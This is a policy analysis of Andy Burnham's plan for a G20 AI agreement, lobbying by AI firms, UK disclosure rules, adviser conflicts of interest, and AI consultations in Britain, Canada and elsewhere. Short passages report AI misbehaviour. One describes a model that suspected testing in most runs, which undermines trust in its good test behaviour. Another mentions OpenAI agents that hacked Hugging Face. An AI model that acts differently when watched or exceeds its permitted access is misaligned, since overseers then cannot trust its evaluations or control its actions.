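Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, said in September that he would use it to broker a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He also said that governments, not technology companies, should take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*).

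On 30 November the prime minister gave details to the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of House of Commons committees question him. He wanted a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles, and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. The AI Security Institute, which grew out of Sunak's 2023 meeting with AI executives, would publish details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami in mid-December, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Despite pressure from Parliament, a dedicated British AI law would have to wait for international agreement, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

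Burnham's plan differs from the Évian proposals on leadership and membership. He wants Britain to bring countries together through a group that includes China, whereas Amodei wanted an alliance without it. The plan's principles are closer to what companies had proposed, but each has at least one other plausible source.

| Burnham's principle | Similar idea from the companies | Other possible source |
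|---|---|---|
| Control: AI does what people want, and they can step in when it goes wrong | Amodei's November proposal that government could block risky training | The AI Security Institute's warning that AI could outpace human control |
| Transparency: developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly | The 2023 White House promise to share information about risks | The EU's AI Act, which requires incident reports for models with systemic risk |
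| Verification: independent experts check how developers manage risks | Altman's call for testing standards and impartial analysis | The institute's own testing since 2023 |
| AI for good: it serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Amodei's call for controlled access to frontier models | A rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in November |

### Where the principles came from

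Burnham told the committee that he had spoken to leading figures in the AI labs, "including Anthropic", and that some of them thought intervention was needed. "This intervention you are hearing today has come from those conversations," he said, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He also named the institute and other national leaders as sources.

Dür found that politicians tend to deny that anyone influenced them, so Burnham's mention of the labs is unusual evidence. But he had a reason to mention them, because a warning is more persuasive when it comes from the people who sell the product. Sunak gave a similar account of 2023, recalling that the pace of development had been "surprising even to" the three executives, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

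Burnham's latest conversations with Amodei and Hassabis can explain only so much of his policy, because they took place on Saturday 28 November, two months after he had announced the G20 plan. He asked both of them what governments should be doing, then addressed the same question in his speech to MPs on Monday. He had time to add a point to the speech, but hardly enough to design an international policy. He may also have talked to the companies earlier in the autumn.

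Burnham told the committee that the independent experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", an idea that may have come from Amodei. Amodei's proposed law, published earlier that month, would have put evaluators inside companies. Downing Street's written version of the principles leaves this idea out, so it may have been a late or tentative addition. But the institute had its own reason to want it, because its chief scientist had said in 2025 that some experiments were possible only inside the companies.

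The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned Burnham in a letter dated 29 November that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they knew of no method for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. Burnham received the letter the day before he spoke, so it probably put in writing advice he had already heard. The passages he read out describe a danger but no remedy, so they explain the urgency of his speech better than they explain its four principles.

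The letter also depended partly on the companies, which supplied some of its evidence that AI was speeding up research. Anthropic, for example, reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Other evidence came from the institute's own tests. In 85% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected that it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests harder to trust.

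Another possible source is a report that Liam Byrne's parliamentary committee had published about two weeks earlier. Byrne told Burnham that his principles "echo a lot of the principles" in it. Byrne had an interest in claiming some credit, and the similarity does not prove that Burnham's staff used the report. But it was public before the weekend calls, so it could have shaped the speech at least as easily as the calls could.

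MPs had more trouble than the chief executives getting a meeting. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that it had asked in July to meet the institute, and that nobody had confirmed the request until that week.

Burnham was also under pressure to act. In late November, a cyberattack that he thought AI had enabled took services at the work and pensions ministry offline. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. In September he had faced questions in Parliament after an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, publicly said there was a more than 10% chance that AI could threaten human survival within ten years, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic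 expert warns of catastrophe*.

The companies therefore probably added to Burnham's alarm, and Amodei may have suggested the embedded experts. The main principles were too common by 2026 to trace to any one company. The choice of the G20 went against what Amodei and Hassabis had proposed in June.

### The call with Altman

Burnham spoke to Altman by telephone on 7 December, and Downing Street published a five-sentence read-out the next day. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the two discussed the need for international agreement on guardrails, and Altman welcomed "the UK's leadership". They agreed on the importance of "close alignment" in managing AI's risks while using it to drive growth and improve public services.

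The read-out does not record whether Altman accepted any of the four principles, and it does not mention independent experts. In June his chief lobbyist had said that the United States would lead the work on standards. Altman may since have come to prefer British leadership, or he may just have been polite. The read-out also does not show whether he asked Burnham for anything, although OpenAI already had a memorandum with the British government and an interest in the public services the two men discussed.

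Downing Street's account of the earlier calls was slightly more informative. It listed the questions Burnham had asked Amodei and Hassabis, but not their answers. The questions included what they were seeing in their own research and how worried they were about the pace of progress.

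## Britain, 2024 to 2026: undisclosed meetings and advisers who joined AI companies

Downing Street published its read-out of Burnham's call with Altman the next day. British disclosure rules would have let it delay publication until the end of March 2027, and the entry would have named OpenAI but not Altman. The rules also leave out many contacts. Much of what the public knows about technology companies' dealings with the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, comes from journalists who spent months asking for records that nobody had to publish.

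### What the rules require

Departments publish ministers' meetings with outside organisations every quarter, according to the Cabinet Office's *Ministers' overseas travel and meetings* (2025). Each list is due three months after the quarter ends, so the public learns of a meeting three to six months after it happened. An entry gives the minister, the date, the organisation and the purpose. Departments are supposed to state the main topics and any policy affected, and to avoid descriptions such as "introductory meeting". They do not have to record what anyone asked for or promised.

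Ministers do not normally have to declare meetings with companies at party conferences. They need to declare receptions and visits only if they had a substantial discussion of government business there. A department may also omit a meeting if it could refuse a freedom of information request about it, for example because the meeting concerned unfinished policy or commercial secrets.

The Cabinet Office sets out narrower rules for civil servants and political advisers in *Senior Officials’ business expenses, hospitality received and meetings with external organisations* (2024) and *Special advisers’ gifts and hospitality received, and meetings with Senior Media Figures* (2024).

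| | Meetings that departments must publish | Who or what falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | Official meetings with any outside organisation | Requests and promises made in the meeting |
| Senior officials | Those of permanent secretaries, directors general, finance and commercial directors, and directors in charge of major projects | Other directors, even if they run AI policy |
| Special advisers | Only those with senior media figures, such as newspaper editors | Meetings with companies and lobbyists |

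Special advisers are political appointees who help ministers make policy and often decide who gets to see them. An adviser must publish the topic of a meeting with a newspaper editor, but need not disclose a meeting with Google about AI regulation. If Google paid for lunch, the adviser would have to declare the meal but not what they discussed. The last Conservative government refused to extend the rules to advisers' other meetings, according to the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption (2024). The Cabinet Office was still publishing the same limited information for April to June 2026. Companies' in-house lobbyists need not report their contacts with ministers either, according to the Morning Star (2026).

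### Varun Chandra's 16 meetings

Varun Chandra ran Hakluyt, a corporate intelligence firm founded by former British spies, before becoming Starmer's business adviser in 2024. Between October 2024 and October 2025 he held 16 meetings with executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Apple and Meta. The government had disclosed none of them before The Guardian obtained civil servants' logs of the meetings and reported on them in 2026. Getting the logs took the newspaper four freedom of information requests over 12 months.

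Officials had redacted parts of the minutes, but the remaining text suggests that Chandra agreed to help Siobhan Wilson, Oracle's top executive in Britain, meet Starmer. He also did preparatory work for a meeting between Starmer and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Executives from Meta, Microsoft and Oracle raised AI, data centres and "AI growth zones", areas where data centres get preferential planning approval. Regulatory reform came up in at least four meetings. In one, Joel Kaplan of Meta gave Chandra feedback on British regulation. In another, Chandra and three Apple executives discussed the government's "commitment to removing barriers for businesses".

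On the day of the Apple meeting, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, ordered regulators to cut rules that held back growth. Chandra may only have been telling Apple about a decision the government had already made, since he had reportedly inspired the overhaul and a chancellor is unlikely to draw up such an order in an afternoon. The published minutes do not show whether Apple or anyone else had asked for the overhaul earlier.

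Downing Street replied that meeting businesses was "a core and entirely expected part" of Chandra's job, and that he had helped secure a trade deal with the United States and record American investment. His job does explain why he held the meetings, but not why the public could not know about them. Ministers also meet businesses as part of their jobs, and their departments publish lists of those meetings. The investment claim needs some caution too, because the Guardian had found that many of the promised deals were "phantom investments", some of which were existing data centres presented as new. OpenAI had also paused a multibillion-pound data centre in North Tyneside.

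The sixteen meetings are a minimum, because the newspaper got records for only six companies, and these did not include OpenAI or Anthropic. When it asked for all of Chandra's outside meetings, the Cabinet Office called the request "vexatious" and too burdensome to answer. Geoghegan (2026), in *The 700 freebies*, found that Chandra had declared 47 meals and events, more than any other special adviser, and that OpenAI was among the hosts. Nobody had to record what he discussed with OpenAI.

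Chandra also held high-level meetings on AI policy while owning a stake in a $50 million Hakluyt fund that had invested in AI companies, according to openDemocracy's *No 10 advisor involved in AI policy has financial interests in AI*. None of this seems to have hurt his standing with Starmer, who also made him trade and investment envoy to the United States in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Starmer Taps Chandra as UK Trade and Investment Envoy to US* (2026). He was still the prime minister's business adviser under Burnham that August.

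### The 161 meetings and the "sense check"

*Revealed*, an investigation by the British news site Democracy for Sale, counted 161 meetings between the technology industry and the government from July to December 2024, Labour's first half-year in office, or about six a week. Ministers held 90 with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and senior officials in two departments held 47 with the same companies. The other 24 were with two lobby groups, TechUK and the Startup Coalition. Google had 46 meetings, more than any other company. The Guardian's *Minister accused of being too close to big tech* (2025) found that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had 28 meetings in six months with people in or close to the industry.

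The total of 161 covers far more than AI, because the same companies sell phones, advertising and cloud computing, and had business with ministers on competition and online safety. The count leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and special advisers such as Chandra. Some meetings may be counted twice, because a meeting between a company and ministers from two departments appears in both departments' lists, and the article does not explain how it treated duplicates. Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University, told the site that many in civil society found this government harder to talk to about technology than the last one. The article gives no figures for meetings with trade unions, charities or universities, which would be better evidence.

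Documents that the site obtained show that Kyle met Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for 25 minutes on 24 July 2024, less than three weeks after Labour took office. With half a dozen civil servants present, they discussed using AI in public services, particularly health. According to the official record, Hassabis agreed to act as a "sense check" from industry on the government's work on "AI opportunities, legislation and safety".

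Democracy for Sale writes that Kyle asked Hassabis to do this, but the sentence it quotes records only that he agreed, so either of them could have suggested it. The sentence does not show whether Hassabis later commented on a draft, or whether officials changed one because of him. It does show that Kyle was content to have the head of an AI developer advise him on legislation that might apply to that developer.

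Kyle's department said that it made "no apologies for regularly engaging with the sector" and that it always acted in the public interest. Speaking for the government in a House of Lords debate on AI and copyright, Baroness Jones called it unfair and unfounded to say that ministers listened only to big technology companies.

### Amazon and the competition regulator

In September 2024 Kyle and Reeves spoke by video to four executives from Amazon's cloud business. The head of that business, Matt Garman, asked for their views on the Competition and Markets Authority, which was investigating both the cloud business and Amazon's £3 billion investment in Anthropic. Kyle pointed out that the authority was independent, but also called himself the "sector's champion" and said he "would advocate" for Amazon. The call was described as an introductory meeting on government priorities, with no mention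 of Kyle's offer.

Later that month the authority dropped its investigation of the Anthropic investment, after concluding that the deal did not legally qualify for a merger investigation. It kept its other investigation of Amazon open, which is hard to explain if Kyle had persuaded it to leave the company alone.

Ministers intervened more directly in January 2025, when they reportedly pushed out the authority's chair, Marcus Bokkerink. He had been preparing to use new powers against technology monopolies. Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon in Britain, became interim chair. According to The Guardian, Reeves later said that businesses, "especially in tech", used to complain about the authority all the time, and that this had "changed a lot" since she got rid of Bokkerink.

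Her remark is better evidence of influence than anything in Chandra's minutes, because she linked the removal to what companies had been telling ministers. But she was talking about complaints from businesses in general, and the government had made growth its priority anyway. The decision also concerned competition rather than AI safety.

### Four AI policies and the meetings around them

Matt Clifford, a technology investor who advised Starmer, wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government published in January 2025. It made 50 recommendations on subjects such as computing power, data and the use of AI in public services. The "sense check" connects the plan to a meeting, since it covered "AI opportunities" and Hassabis agreed to it when the work had barely begun. Hassabis also received a formal advisory role when the plan came out. But without his comments or an early draft,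 nobody outside government can tell what he changed. Scrutiny was harder still because lists of ministers' meetings from October to December 2024, while the plan was awaiting publication, were not due until the end of March 2025.

Chandra's minutes connect the growth zones to meetings with Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, but the Guardian does not date those meetings. The plan recommended the zones, so executives who raised them after January 2025 were discussing an existing policy. The executives may have influenced where the zones went or how much their electricity cost, but the published extracts do not show this.

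The third policy was a pair of memoranda of understanding with AI companies. Anthropic signed one in February 2025, mainly about using AI in public services. OpenAI's, which Kyle and Altman signed that July, also covered investment in data centres and the exchange of technical information with the AI Security Institute. Neither obliges the government to buy anything. Officials must have met the companies to agree the memoranda, but Chandra's minutes and the 161 meetings cannot show how those talks began, because neither company was among those covered.

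A memorandum of this kind may still be very useful to a company. It gives staff a reason to keep talking to officials, and the company can show other customers that it is publicly associated with the government. The benefit to the government looks smaller since OpenAI paused its work in North Tyneside, a decision the company blamed on energy costs and regulation.

The last of the four is the lack of a law on the most powerful AI models. Labour promised one in July 2024, but no bill had followed by the time Burnham decided to seek international agreement first. Hassabis's "sense check" explicitly covered legislation, though the record does not show whether he wanted a bill, a weaker bill or none. Starmer also had a reason to wait that was unrelated to Google, since he wanted a trade deal with Trump, who opposed strict regulation of American AI companies.

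MPs have kept asking about legislation. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about the OpenAI agents that had hacked the company Hugging Face in July. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering "additional statutory requirements". Five days later Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the AI Security Institute for testing, which no law required it to do.

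A foreign office minister gave the government's position in a written answer on 3 December (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). He mentioned the institute's "strong relationships" with developers, its pre-release tests and Burnham's plans for the G20. He did not mention a bill, but the question was about talks with Washington, so the omission means little by itself.

### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

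Clifford was Sunak's representative for the Bletchley Park AI summit, then wrote Starmer's Action Plan and advised him on carrying it out. Democracy for Sale found that Entrepreneur First, the investment firm he co-founded, held stakes in 449 technology companies, and that he had dozens more holdings in his own name. He had declared hundreds of interests to the technology department, which did not publish them. At least eight of the firm's companies were connected with the Startup Coalition, one of the two lobby groups in the count of 161 meetings, and the firm's chief operating officer sat on the coalition's board.

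He announced in June 2025 that he would leave the adviser's job for personal reasons, according to The Guardian's *Keir Starmer’s AI tsar to step down after six months in role* (2025). But he remained chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a post he had held since July 2022. ARIA spends public money on high-risk science, some of it related to AI.

On 2 September 2026 Clifford said he was joining Anthropic as managing director for international affairs, to lead its work with governments outside North America. He explained, in remarks quoted by The Stack, that decisions about AI's impact "shouldn't be made by any one actor" and that Anthropic took this seriously. He planned to remain chair of ARIA.

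In a letter two days later, Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment officials had made before they agreed to it, and how they would protect ARIA's independence. She also asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having Clifford leave the room.

Clifford resigned from ARIA on 6 September and announced it the next day. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, noted that The Guardian described Clifford as forced out under pressure from senior MPs, while Clifford presented the decision as his own, saying he did not want his new job to become "a distraction" from ARIA's work. The two accounts could both be true, since he might not have expected a distraction if MPs had not objected. Onwurah said that questions remained (*Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair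 over Anthropic role*, Times Higher Education, 2026).

The science minister, Chris McDonald, replied to her on 18 September that officials had known about the Anthropic job since 31 July and had agreed safeguards in August with the department's most senior civil servant (McDonald, 2026). Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and ARIA's information would not go to the company. So the government had judged the conflict manageable, but public reaction made the arrangement untenable in less than a week.

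McDonald also agreed that Clifford could stay as chair until 6 November, so Clifford held both posts for about nine weeks despite resigning. During that time ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. Clifford had to withdraw from decisions about the wider AI sector if they might give Anthropic a "disproportionate benefit". That wording seems to let him take part in decisions that helped all AI companies equally, including Anthropic.

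McDonald did not answer Onwurah's question about whether some conflicts are too serious for such measures. He expressed confidence in the safeguards but asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the new department's handling of conflicts of interest.

In an opinion piece, *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, Darling (2026) objected that British start-ups would now have to compete with Clifford, the country's best-connected AI lobbyist, who was supposed to be their champion. Darling also pointed out that Sunak, who in 2023 had announced Anthropic's promise of early access to its models, works with the company.

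None of this shows that either man favoured Anthropic while he worked for the government. Clifford joined the company more than a year and a half after the Action Plan came out. Both men could be useful to Anthropic even if they did it no favours in office, because they know which officials matter and how a prime minister's office makes decisions. Darling's worry about start-ups is therefore easier to support than suspicion about the plan itself.

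### How the government vets such moves

The checks on jobs people take after government depend on which post they are leaving. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments advised ministers and the most senior officials on these jobs until the government closed it in October 2025. Thomas-Symonds (2025), the Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament that the Civil Service Commission would take over cases involving the most senior civil servants and special advisers. Former ministers now go to the prime minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards (2026), who described the transfer in his annual report. Departments handle less senior officials themselves, and the Cabinet Office publishes summaries of its advice to directors and deputy directors.

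Breaking the Business Appointment Rules has had few consequences. In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a standards watchdog, was still urging the government to explore sanctions, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026).

Clifford's case went through a different process because he was not leaving ARIA when he accepted the Anthropic job. His department assessed him under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies, which covers conflicts between posts held at the same time. His earlier work for Starmer raised the separate question of what a former adviser on AI policy may do for an AI company. McDonald's letter deals only with ARIA, and it is unclear whether anyone vetted the move in light of his advisory work.

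## Public consultations: who is heard without a meeting

Few of the people AI policy affects will ever meet a minister or prime minister. Their main formal way to influence it is to respond to public consultations. Ministers do not have to follow the majority of responses, but a consultation usually leaves a fuller record than a private meeting, because outsiders can see what the government proposed, how people responded and sometimes why ministers made their decision.

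### What makes a consultation fair

Four standards matter most.

1. The question is open, so ministers could still choose any of the options they list.
2. People have enough time to understand the proposal and answer it.
3. The government publishes the responses, so outsiders can check its summary against them.
4. The government gives a reasoned reply that explains what it accepted, what it rejected and why.

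*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) judges AI consultations by five questions, including whether officials tried to reach a broad cross-section of the public. It reports that few people respond to these consultations, and that those who do tend to be policy insiders, whom officials already hear from.

California's working group on frontier AI came close to these standards in 2025. It published a draft in March and received more than 60 submissions. Academics, businesses and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the group summarised the criticisms and explained how it had used them, but did not say who had made each one.

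### Britain's proposal on AI and copyright

Developers copy huge numbers of texts, images and recordings to train a model. In Britain this requires the copyright holders' permission unless an exception applies, and the exception for data mining (automated analysis of large amounts of material) covers only non-commercial research. A Conservative government proposed a much wider exception in 2022, then dropped it after the creative industries objected. On 17 December 2024 the Labour government opened a ten-week consultation on four options and said it preferred the last.

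The UK Government has published two sets of results. Its *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) counted only online responses, while its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also counted preferences people had emailed.

| Option | Online responses | All responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Leave the law as it is | 7% | 10% |
| 1. Strengthen copyright and require a licence in all cases | 88% | 81% |
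| 2. Allow data mining for any purpose | 0.5% | Very few |
| 3. Allow data mining unless the right holder opts out, with more transparency from developers (the government's preference) | 3% | 3% |

Under option 3, a developer could have copied any work to which it had lawful access, such as a page on the open internet, unless the right holder had reserved the rights in a machine-readable form. One example is a website's robots.txt file, which tells automated crawlers which pages not to visit. A photographer could put that instruction on her own site, but not on every other site that showed her picture.

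The option's effect depended on how many right holders opted out. Artists expected that few would manage to, which would give developers almost as much free material as option 2 and make licences hard to sell. Several developers of foundation models expected most right holders to opt out, leaving developers with little gain. Both groups therefore opposed the compromise.

Google supported a modified version of option 3. The lobby group TechUK said some of its members saw it as the "minimum bar necessary" to keep Britain competitive. OpenAI worried that it would have to check for newly reserved works before each training run. Several other developers wanted option 2.

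Google and other large technology companies often met ministers in the months before the consultation. Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published during the consultation, also recommended looser rules on data mining. However, the EU already had a similar exception with an opt-out, and the government saw alignment with EU law as an advantage, so ministers could have arrived at the idea without a company suggesting it.

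### The campaign and the retreat

The government received 11,520 responses and, after the consultation closed, promised that a person would read every one without using AI. About 80 officials did the work, or roughly 144 responses each.

Just under a third of the responses followed campaigners' templates. Even if all of these had supported option 1, removing them would leave its support above 70%. The larger problem is that artists and right holders had much more reason to respond than people who might benefit from cheaper AI tools. The responses are therefore good evidence of what the creative industries wanted, but they don't measure public opinion.

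Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) says those industries ran a "well-coordinated campaign". Elton John and Paul McCartney were among the campaign's best-known supporters, according to *If authors can’t make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026), an interview published by ALCS, a society that collects payments for writers. Newspapers also had a commercial stake in the dispute they were reporting. The *Financial Times* and the newspapers' trade body both told the government they wanted to keep strong copyright.

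The House of Lords gave the campaign power that a consultation response does not have. Peers tried to add copyright provisions to a government data bill, which went back and forth between the two Houses in exchanges that Wiggin's *AI and Copyright* calls "drawn-out". To get the bill passed, the government agreed to publish an economic assessment of all four options and a report on copyright and AI by 18 March 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026). The same paper says ministers had acknowledged that stating a preference in the consultation was an error.

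By that deadline, ministers had dropped option 3, citing respondents' strong views, gaps in the evidence, and court cases and new rules abroad. The evidence did have gaps, as the UK Government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* did not put a monetary value on the costs and benefits of any option.

### How much access counted

This case suggests that frequent meetings with ministers do not guarantee the policy a company wants. The large technology companies had such meetings and a sympathetic technology secretary, and the government's first preference was close to what some of them wanted. Their access may have helped to put the exception on the agenda, but it did not save the exception from opposition in the House of Lords and a popular campaign.

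Losing option 3 hurt the companies less than it might seem. Large developers told the government that they trained their main models outside Britain, usually in the United States, where British copyright law does not govern the copying. Some right holders wanted developers of those models to comply with British law before selling them in Britain, which would have hurt OpenAI or Google much more. The government declined to require this, partly because it feared that companies would withdraw their products.

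The artists did not get all they wanted either. Most respondents chose stronger copyright, but the government left the law unchanged. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) points out that copying protected works for commercial AI training in Britain still requires a licence. But right holders cannot easily enforce this without knowing which works a developer used, and the government has not yet required developers to disclose this. In August 2026 the government answered Phelan's petition for such a requirement, *Protect creators' rights*, by promising to look at best practice.

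The consultation also helped the creative industries get meetings with ministers. Between July and September 2025 the technology and culture secretaries held three round-table meetings with the creative industries, AI companies and academics, and officials later set up four working groups with more than 50 members.

Much of the UK's policy on AI and copyright remains unsettled. On 13 October 2026 Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, asked which minister was now responsible for it. She also asked when the government would open a consultation on digital replicas (AI copies of a person's voice or face), which it had planned for the summer (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). A week later, International Business Times UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reported a leaked Australian plan for an opt-out, so the idea is still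 under consideration elsewhere.

By the four standards, Britain did well on time and on its reply, which set out the arguments for each option and named many of the organisations that made them. It did worst on openness at the start, because it asked people to comment on a choice it seemed to have already made.

### Canada's 30-day sprint

On 26 September 2025, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced a task force of experts and a public consultation to prepare a national AI strategy (Government of Canada (2025)). The public had only the month of October to respond, and the government called the exercise a "sprint". Solomon said "We can't talk ourselves to death on this" and argued that a longer timetable risked producing an outdated policy (BetaKit, *Minister Evan Solomon reveals Canada's AI Task Force*).

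Decoder.ca's *Ottawa Names 26-Member Task Force to Renew AI Strategy* (2025) lists Joelle Pineau of Cohere, Canada's best-known developer of language models, and Patrick Pichette of the investment firm Inovia among the task force's members. ISED, the innovation ministry that ran the consultation, says on its page *AI Strategy Task Force* that the group drew on industry, academia and civil society. But civil society groups objected in an open letter that such groups and human rights experts were missing. The signatories boycotted the consultation and set up their own.

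Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, describes a second protest in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*. The original task force had no Black member, although AI systems can discriminate by race. The government added a Black law student after a large group of Black academics complained. Scassa also argues that short deadlines favour people with time and resources. A company with a policy department can write a submission in a month much more easily than a small charity can.

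The task force was supposed to report within about a month, but its papers did not come out until February 2026, and the strategy followed in June. The government could therefore have given the public another month to respond without delaying either.

More than 11,300 people took part, according to the official summary, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). They gave 64,600 answers to 26 questions, so the average participant answered fewer than six. Canada used four language models, made by Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to read the answers and sort them into themes, work for which Britain had used 80 officials. All four companies had an interest in the strategy. There is no sign that this affected the results, but the government could have checked by having people sort a sample of the answers and publishing the comparison.

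Officials said they had checked that at least 90% of the answers were sorted correctly, so up to about 6,500 could be in the wrong category. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* criticized the summary for often not reporting who held a view or how many people shared it. BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* reported that parts of the summary came directly from the models' output.

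Research on the EU's consultation before the AI Act suggests why such checks matter. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) had a language model score 348 submissions from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, rights and explainability. The same respondents had also rated their concerns in a survey. The model gave almost identical scores in five runs, but its safety scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with the survey answers, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. A model can therefore be consistent without measuring what officials think it measures. Canada's task of sorting answers by theme was easier than scoring how strongly people felt, so its results may well be more reliable.

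In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026), also a law professor at Ottawa, found a different fault. He had two AI tools summarise the task force's 32 papers and compared the results with the government's account. The experts disagreed about regulation. Some wanted quick action, while others warned that broad rules would harm Canadian firms. The official summary left out most of this disagreement and presented trust in AI as a goal everyone shared. Geist used the same kind of tool as the government, but anyone can check his results because the government published the papers. Scassa reports that the government also published the raw public responses, which Geist had understood to be missing, and thinks this openness should become standard practice.

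### What the Canadian strategy contained

Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026 (Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026)). It focused on jobs, wider use of AI and national control of the technology, but lacked details on safety, according to *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* (Ha, 2026). *5 things you need to know about Canada’s new AI strategy* (Baxter, 2026) noted promises to protect workers and children but few timelines. The word "copyright" did not appear in the 50-page strategy, although Minister Solomon had promised the year before to address it (Global News' *Canada’s AI strategy doesn’t mention copyright. Ottawa says ‘stay tuned’* (2026)).

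Scassa found repeated calls from the public in the official summary for "meaningful regulation", penalties and strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was not careless. The summary's conclusions reduced these to regulatory clarity, audits, certification and education.

The strategy fits the task force's themes better than it fits those calls, but this is weak evidence that Cohere or any other member influenced it. Most of the themes concerned investment, skills and the spread of AI. The government chose them before it appointed the members, so the members could hardly have caused its preference for those subjects.

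### What three other governments did with the answers

Aaronson and Moreno compared consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States. They listed everyone who responded publicly, grouped them by type, and examined what each government told the public before and after its consultation.

Colombia allowed the least time for comments, nine days in early 2024. Its science ministry received 73 comments on its draft AI "roadmap", more than half of them from academics. One respondent had trouble finding the draft. The ministry published the final version six days after the consultation closed and said that citizens had improved it, but Aaronson and Moreno found that its structure and content had not changed. The ministry told them that it had analysed the comments carefully and used the relevant ones. It had also consulted academics and industry leaders before publishing the draft, and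 the important changes may have happened then.

The American consultation concerned models with openly available weights. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency gave people five weeks in 2024 to answer 9 main questions and 52 sub-questions. Of the 326 responses, 74% came from individuals and 9% from companies. The agency's report that July mentioned the comments but did not show how they affected its conclusions.

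Australia did better in 2023, when it allowed about nine weeks for submissions, received 510 and held meetings around the country. In January 2024 it published a response that linked public concerns to planned measures, including a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards. But 64 participants had more access than others because they attended round tables with ministers, and Aaronson and Moreno could not find out who they were.

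The paper concludes that none of the three governments was truly "responsive", because none changed its policy much after hearing from the public. That seems a little harsh on Australia, which came much closer to giving a reasoned reply than the other two. The paper also stresses that less than 1% of each population took part, but a British consultation with a similarly small turnout, also below 1%, helped to defeat the government's own proposal. Who responds, and whether anyone in parliament takes up their case, probably matters more than the share of the population that takes part.

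### The evidence in American comments

American agencies have a stronger legal duty when they make binding rules. They must generally publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version, and a court can review whether they did. In theory, the duty to consider comments rewards companies that can overwhelm officials with technical material, a danger that the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "information capture".

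Tran and colleagues tested part of this theory in November 2026. They checked a language model's output against comments they had labelled by hand before using it to extract the sources cited in the 2,664 comments on AI policy in their dataset. They then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

Businesses gave fewer citations than most other organisations. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations gave 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Individuals gave the fewest citations. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but the other groups did not differ reliably from businesses in how often they cited their own.

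The results make it less likely that companies win by overwhelming officials with research. Companies may still have an information advantage, because they can describe their own unpublished tests or costs without citing anything. Tran and colleagues excluded comments shorter than two pages. Individuals had sent about four in five of these, so the study covers organised commenters better than ordinary citizens.

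Companies may gain more by concentrating on one kind of argument. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of comments on American rules in general, found that 63% of industry comments focused on economic concerns and 67% of law firms' comments on legal ones, while individuals' comments covered many subjects. An official may find it easier to identify a shared request in fifty industry letters about cost than in five hundred letters from individuals about different problems.

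Even a detailed official reply does not prove that a comment had any effect. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of cases where agencies cited a comment, they made no related change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments from well-resourced groups to reject them, which helps them defend the rule in court.

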